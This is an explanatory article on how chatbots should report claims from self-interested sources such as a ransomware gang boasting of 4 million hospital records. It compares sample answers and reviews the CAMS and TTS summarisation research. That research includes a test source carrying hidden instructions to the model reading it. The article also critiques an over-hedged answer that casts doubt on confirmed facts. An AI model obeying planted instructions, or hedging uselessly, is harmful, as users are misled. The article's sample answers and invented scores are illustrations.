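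The answer to a simple question can be shorter than six sentences. The third and fourth items often need only a clause each. When someone has already disproved the claim, as with 0APT's invented victims, the answer can be very short and consist mostly of the first item.

### Three answers to the hospital question

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether hackers have 4 million patient records. The chatbot has found the hospital's statement, two trackers that copied the gang's post, and a story in a local newspaper, the Evening Post. The paper's reporter reached six patients named in the gang's 20 sample files, and all six confirmed details of recent appointments.

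A credulous answer might read:

> Yes. Hackers have stolen 4 million patient records from the hospital group, and the Evening Post has confirmed that the data is genuine. The hackers will publish everything in seven days unless the hospital pays.

An over-hedged answer might read:

> There are unconfirmed reports of a cyber incident at the hospital group. Some claims about patient data are disputed, and I can't verify them. The situation may change, and I can make mistakes, so it's worth checking official sources.

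A good answer might read:

> As of Thursday evening, the gang very probably has some patient records, but only its own word supports its claim to have taken 4 million. The hospital group has confirmed an IT incident but hasn't said whether anyone took patient data. The Evening Post reached six patients named in files that the gang published, and they confirmed details of recent appointments. The gang has shown only 20 files. A large number adds to the pressure on the hospital to pay, and this gang has exaggerated before. A count by the regulator or outside investigators would help settle the total. Until then, it's sensible to be suspicious of anyone who contacts you and mentions your treatment. To ask about your own records, you can call the hospital on a number you already have.

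| What the patient needs to know | Credulous | Over-hedged | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did anyone take patient data? | "Yes" | "Alleged" | "Very probably", with the evidence |
| Whose figure is 4 million? | Reads as established fact | Leaves the figure out | The gang's |
| Who has checked the files? | The Evening Post, for all "the data" | Nobody, apparently | The Evening Post, for six patients |
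| Why might the gang inflate the number? | No explanation | No explanation | It wants the hospital to pay |
| What would settle the number? | Treats it as settled | No indication | A count by someone independent |
| What can the patient do? | No advice | "Check official sources" | Two specific steps |

The credulous answer cites actual reporting by a real newspaper, but treats six confirmed appointments as confirmation of 4 million records. Its last sentence also states the gang's threat and promise as fact, though nobody knows whether the gang will publish everything on that day or whether payment would prevent it.

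Nearly every phrase in the over-hedged answer misleads, though it contains no plain falsehood about the theft. "Alleged" casts doubt on an incident that the hospital has confirmed. "Disputed" suggests that somebody has denied losing data, but the hospital has only declined to comment. "I can't verify them" is true of the chatbot, but a reporter has partly verified the claims. The official source the answer recommends is the hospital, which isn't answering the question.

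The over-hedged answer may well be worse for this patient than the credulous one, because a patient who reads it may do nothing. A patient who believes the credulous answer will be wrong about the number but will probably watch for fraudulent calls. The credulous answer, however, helps the gang more and does more harm to the hospital.

The good answer is the longest, at roughly four times the length of the credulous one. Many people will read only its first sentence, so that sentence covers both the theft and the total. On a phone, a chatbot could reasonably give that sentence, the newspaper's finding and the advice, and leave the rest for a follow-up question.

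### What to leave out

A chatbot shouldn't link to the stolen files, because they contain other patients' records and every visit helps the gang show that people are looking. Under OpenAI's privacy rule, a model must refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people even if the information is online, and neither users nor developers can override this. The chatbot can usually also leave out the gang's slogans, boasts and name for the victim ("client"), because they contain no information about the records.

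Leaving out details can wrong the user. A patient who wants to change a password or warn a relative before the files appear needs the date from the countdown, and people affected by the Butler County theft needed the gang's name. If the gang says it took psychiatric notes, psychiatric patients have more reason than anyone to hear about it, even though that detail will frighten patients and suit the gang.

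A reasonable test is whether the detail would change what this user does or believes about their own situation. If so, the chatbot should include it and say who claimed it. The chatbot should leave out details that fail this test and whose spread benefits the claimant.

When the chatbot withholds something the user asked for, it should say so. OpenAI already requires this where a local law forces a model to remove content. The model has to state what type of information it removed and why, without revealing it. The same practice suits leaked data. The chatbot could tell a patient, "The gang has published sample files. I'm not linking to them because they contain other people's medical records." This leaves the patient better informed than silence would, and it doesn't send anyone to the site.

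### A patient, an analyst and a journalist

Which details are worth including depends on who is asking about the hospital, but a chatbot's confidence in each part of the claim shouldn't change from user to user, because the evidence is the same.

A security analyst often needs the gang's exact words. If the post offers "4M rows", that could be a table with a hundred entries for each of 40,000 patients. Changing "rows" to "records" in a summary hides that possibility, and changing it to "patients" rules it out. HookPhish mistook the heading of KryBit's post about 0APT for a company's name, and anyone who saw the exact heading would have spotted the mistake.

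For an analyst, the chatbot should quote the post, give its date and the page where the chatbot found the text, and say whether that page is the leak site or a copy. It should include the countdown, the file list and the gang's name. Quotation marks show the analyst whose words these are. They also help because OpenAI's models should treat quoted text as having no authority to give instructions.

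A chatbot can't check that somebody is an analyst, but it rarely needs to. The wording of a gang's post isn't dangerous in the way that patients' records are, so the chatbot can give the exact words to any patient or analyst who asks. It should refuse to share the records with anyone, including analysts.

A journalist needs to know where each piece of information came from, because an error in a published story reaches far more people than one in a private chat. The most useful answer separates original reporting from pages that copied the post. It lists who has asked the hospital about patient data, what the hospital replied, and what nobody seems to have asked. It should also flag any mismatch between a listing and its screenshots.

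If the journalist wants a draft, each sentence should carry its own attribution so that it can safely be quoted alone. The chatbot should also make clear that its answer isn't a second source. It has read pages the journalist could read, so writing "an AI system confirmed the figure" would count the gang's claim twice.

### Turning the order into an instruction

A developer could put the order into a system prompt, or into the written rules that it trains a model to follow. One possible wording, which nobody has tested, is:

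When a claim comes from someone who gains if people believe it, an AI system should name that person or group in the same sentence as the claim. It should also say what they gain, if it has evidence for this. It should judge each part of the claim separately, using evidence that doesn't come from them, and count pages that copy one another as one source. It shouldn't lower its confidence in a part that others have verified.

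The last sentence guards against the excessive distrust that cautious prompts produced in other experiments. How well the rest works depends on how much of the source the model can see. Instructions to match claims to the evidence worked much better when research agents had full documents rather than snippets, so a developer should have the model open the pages it plans to cite. If the system stores notes or compresses text, labelled fields for the source and the certainty make the doubt less likely to be lost.

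Users can do a little of this themselves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks chatbots to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources and summarising them. He says the second response is usually better. This is one expert's experience, not a measured result, but developers could easily test it by making the second look automatic.

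### Summaries that keep each claim tied to its source

Most chatbots write first and add citations afterwards, or link whole pages that the reader has to search. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) introduces a system called CAMS that decides what to cite before it writes.

CAMS first has a language model split every document into small, self-contained claims and copy the exact words each one is based on. Ordinary software then searches the document for those words, and CAMS drops any claim whose quotation isn't found. Next, CAMS groups claims from different documents that mean the same thing and marks pairs that contradict each other. It picks the most important groups and writes a summary in which every sentence ends with the labels of the groups it used. Finally, another model checks whether the quoted passages support each sentence, and CAMS repairs or deletes the ones that fail.

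Guan used news stories to compare CAMS with an ordinary language model that cited passages and with Attribute First, an earlier method that selects passages from each document before writing.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Attribute First | CAMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations that support the sentence | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Conflicts between sources that the summary reported | 18% | 22% | 61% |
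| Time for a person to check one claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |

CAMS also did better than Attribute First on 450 facts that two or more documents support, finding 64% of the supporting sources compared with 38%. It did so without citing indiscriminately, since 75% of its citations were correct. A simple method that always added the second most likely source found 57% of the supporting sources, but only 55% of its citations were correct.

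Reporting conflicts between accounts is valuable when relaying hostile claims. Guan notes that software that groups sentences by meaning treats "30 killed" and "47 killed" as very similar, so CAMS checks that each statement implies the other before merging them. The same check should keep the gang's figure of 4 million separate from a later figure of 40,000. It should also separate "the gang says it copied 4 million records" from "the gang copied 4 million records", because the first doesn't imply the second, though Guan didn't test that kind of pair.

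CAMS could work in a gang's favour. When it splits a document into claims, it fills in missing names, times and places so that each claim makes sense alone, but these details don't necessarily include who made the claim. If a story reads "The gang posted on Tuesday. It has 4 million records", the second sentence would become an unattributed claim that the gang has 4 million records, supported by an accurate quotation.

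CAMS also treats a claim as more important when more documents contain it. If three trackers copy one leak-site post, the gang's figure moves up the summary with three correct citations, and a reader could easily mistake the citations for corroboration. Finding more sources for a fact helps only if the sources are independent. Guan says that attribution shows what the documents support but doesn't guarantee that the documents are right.

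The system costs about eight times as much as a single call to a model and adds 65 seconds per summary. It saves a person 22 seconds on each claim they check, so it makes up for the delay after about three checks. That tradeoff is reasonable for the journalist and the analyst, but most patients won't check any claims or wait a minute for an answer.

### Rewarding sources that tell the truth

A summary could also give sources a reason to be accurate. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes Truthful Text Summarization, a system that includes a source only if its claims fit with those of other sources in an informative way.

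TTS splits the sources into two groups at random and drafts a summary of each group. It breaks each draft into claims and judges every source on the claims from the other group's draft, so no source can influence the claims used to judge it. A model records whether the source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. TTS drops sources that score below a threshold and writes the final summary from the rest.

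Simply counting agreement would reward sources that say yes to everything. TTS therefore compares two sources like this:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

Suppose half the claims are true, and two careful reporters are each right 90% of the time. They agree on the same claim 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). One reporter's verdict on a claim matches the other's verdict on an unrelated claim 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.32. Two sources that deny every claim agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score 0. Each source's final score is the average of its scores with all the others.

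Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with enough claims, a source does best by finding out the truth and reporting it. They also tested TTS on two sets of questions. For each question, a model wrote seven sources. Five had the right answer, though one of these was very brief, and two had a wrong one. One of the wrong sources also contained hidden instructions to the model reading it. An ordinary summary gave the right answer to 25% of the questions in one set and 16% in the other. Keeping only claims that most sources supported raised this to 39% and 38%, and TTS raised it to 72% and 77%.

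In another test, the researchers added four sources that contradicted every claim. A majority vote rewarded this bloc and even ranked the deliberately hostile source above the truthful ones. TTS gave the bloc scores close to zero and kept the correct ranking.

Copied pages are a harder case because the proof assumes that sources make their errors independently. Suppose four of seven sources are trackers that copy a gang's post, and the other three are careful reporters. The post supports half the claims and contradicts the other half, with no relation to the truth. Any two copies agree 100% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different ones, so they score 0.5 together, which is more than two careful reporters score. Each copy then averages 0.25, and each reporter only about 0.11. The experiments used a threshold of 0.06, so TTS would keep all seven sources and rank the copies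 highest.

This calculation is greatly simplified, since real trackers leave many claims unaddressed. But it shows that a developer would need to find the copies first and count them as one source. Matching text would catch exact duplicates, but catching reworded ones means working out where each page got its information, which is harder.

The method could also discard the only correct source. One writer worked out that Conti had listed Butler County's files under the wrong sheriff, contradicting every page that repeated the listing. That disagreement would have made TTS more likely to exclude the writer's account, even though it was the only correct one.

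The incentive probably wouldn't influence the gang anyway. TTS rewards sources with a place in the summary, which matters to publishers that want readers, but a gang gets what it wants if any page in the summary carries its figure. At best, trackers and news sites would check more before copying, because repeating errors would reduce their visibility. The method is also expensive for a free chatbot, at about $0.07 per question at commercial prices, though Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on a sample of questions and using the results to build a reputation for each source.

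### Labels beside citations

A simpler aid is a short label next to each link, such as the ratings that NewsGuard and similar companies already give whole websites. But a high rating for the Evening Post next to the sentence "a gang says it has 4 million records" may make the gang's number seem more credible, even if the rating is accurate for the paper.

A label that describes the page's relation to the claim would avoid this:

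- **Evening Post:** reached six patients named in the files
- **Hospital group:** its own statement, doesn't mention patient data
- **Breach tracker:** copies the gang's post

These labels are a proposal, and the evidence for them is indirect. In research on repeated statements, signs that a source was unreliable lowered belief considerably, while plain "false" or "disputed" labels had no reliable effect overall. Those studies used trivia and headlines rather than citations in a chatbot's answer. A model would also have to write the labels, and it could make the same mistakes it makes in its answers. But readers can easily catch a wrong label by opening the page and seeing whether it mentions six patients, whereas they can't check a score of 87 out of 100 that way.

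### A test that blanket distrust fails

A developer who adopts any of these ideas needs to test whether the answers have improved. A chatbot can score well on a test made only of false claims by rejecting everything, or on a test that counts only missing attributions by never mentioning the claim. The test proposed here, which nobody has run, pairs true and false claims from the same source and scores amplification and informativeness separately.

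Each case would be a file of saved web pages about one claim, so that every model gets the same evidence. Half the claims from each claimant would be true and half false, with similar wording and equally impressive numbers. Some cases could use real claims that police, regulators or court records later settled. The rest would use invented gangs and companies, because the outcomes of those cases can't be in a model's training data. Some files should contain too little evidence to settle the claim, as is usual in the first week after a theft.

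Experts would read each file and estimate how probable the claim is on that evidence. They would judge the evidence and not the eventual outcome, so that a chatbot doesn't lose marks for failing to know what nobody knew. Ordinary readers would then give their own estimate before and after reading the chatbot's answer. Call the experts' estimate e, the readers' first estimate b₀ and their second estimate b. Averaged over all the cases:

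amplification = how far b exceeds e (or 0 if it doesn't)

informativeness = |b₀ − e| − |b − e|

Informativeness is positive if the answer moved readers closer to the experts and negative if it moved them away.

Take two claims from one gang. The evidence makes the first 93% likely and the second 5% likely, and readers start at 50% on both. With made-up results for three chatbots, the scores in percentage points would be:

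| Chatbot | Belief in the well-supported claim | Belief in the poorly supported claim | Amplification | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believes everything | 95% | 95% | 46 | −2 |
| Distrusts everything | 20% | 20% | 7.5 | 0 |
| Weighs the evidence | 85% | 10% | 2.5 | 37.5 |

The chatbot that distrusts everything scores nearly as well on amplification as the one that weighs the evidence. But its informativeness score shows that readers learned nothing from it overall, because their loss on the first claim cancelled their gain on the second.

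Claimants want more than to be believed, so graders would also count links to stolen data, slogans, needless countdowns and claims the chatbot raised without a reason. A second checklist would cover help for readers that belief scores also miss, such as whether the answer told an affected person what to do.

Paying readers to evaluate every new version of a model would be slow and expensive. For routine use, a developer could have a model grade the answers against a rubric, as Guo and Wolfe do. They also have a good way to check a rubric. They write sample responses, have people label each one as compliant or not, and see whether grading with the rubric produces the same labels. The three hospital answers could serve as such samples, and a rubric that passes the over-hedged one needs more work.

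The questions should include neutral and leading versions, as in NPR's test, and at least one follow-up, such as whether the patient's own records are among the 4 million. Guo and Wolfe use short conversations in their test and list longer ones, adversarial settings and tool use among their next steps. A test of claims from hostile sources should include all three from the start.
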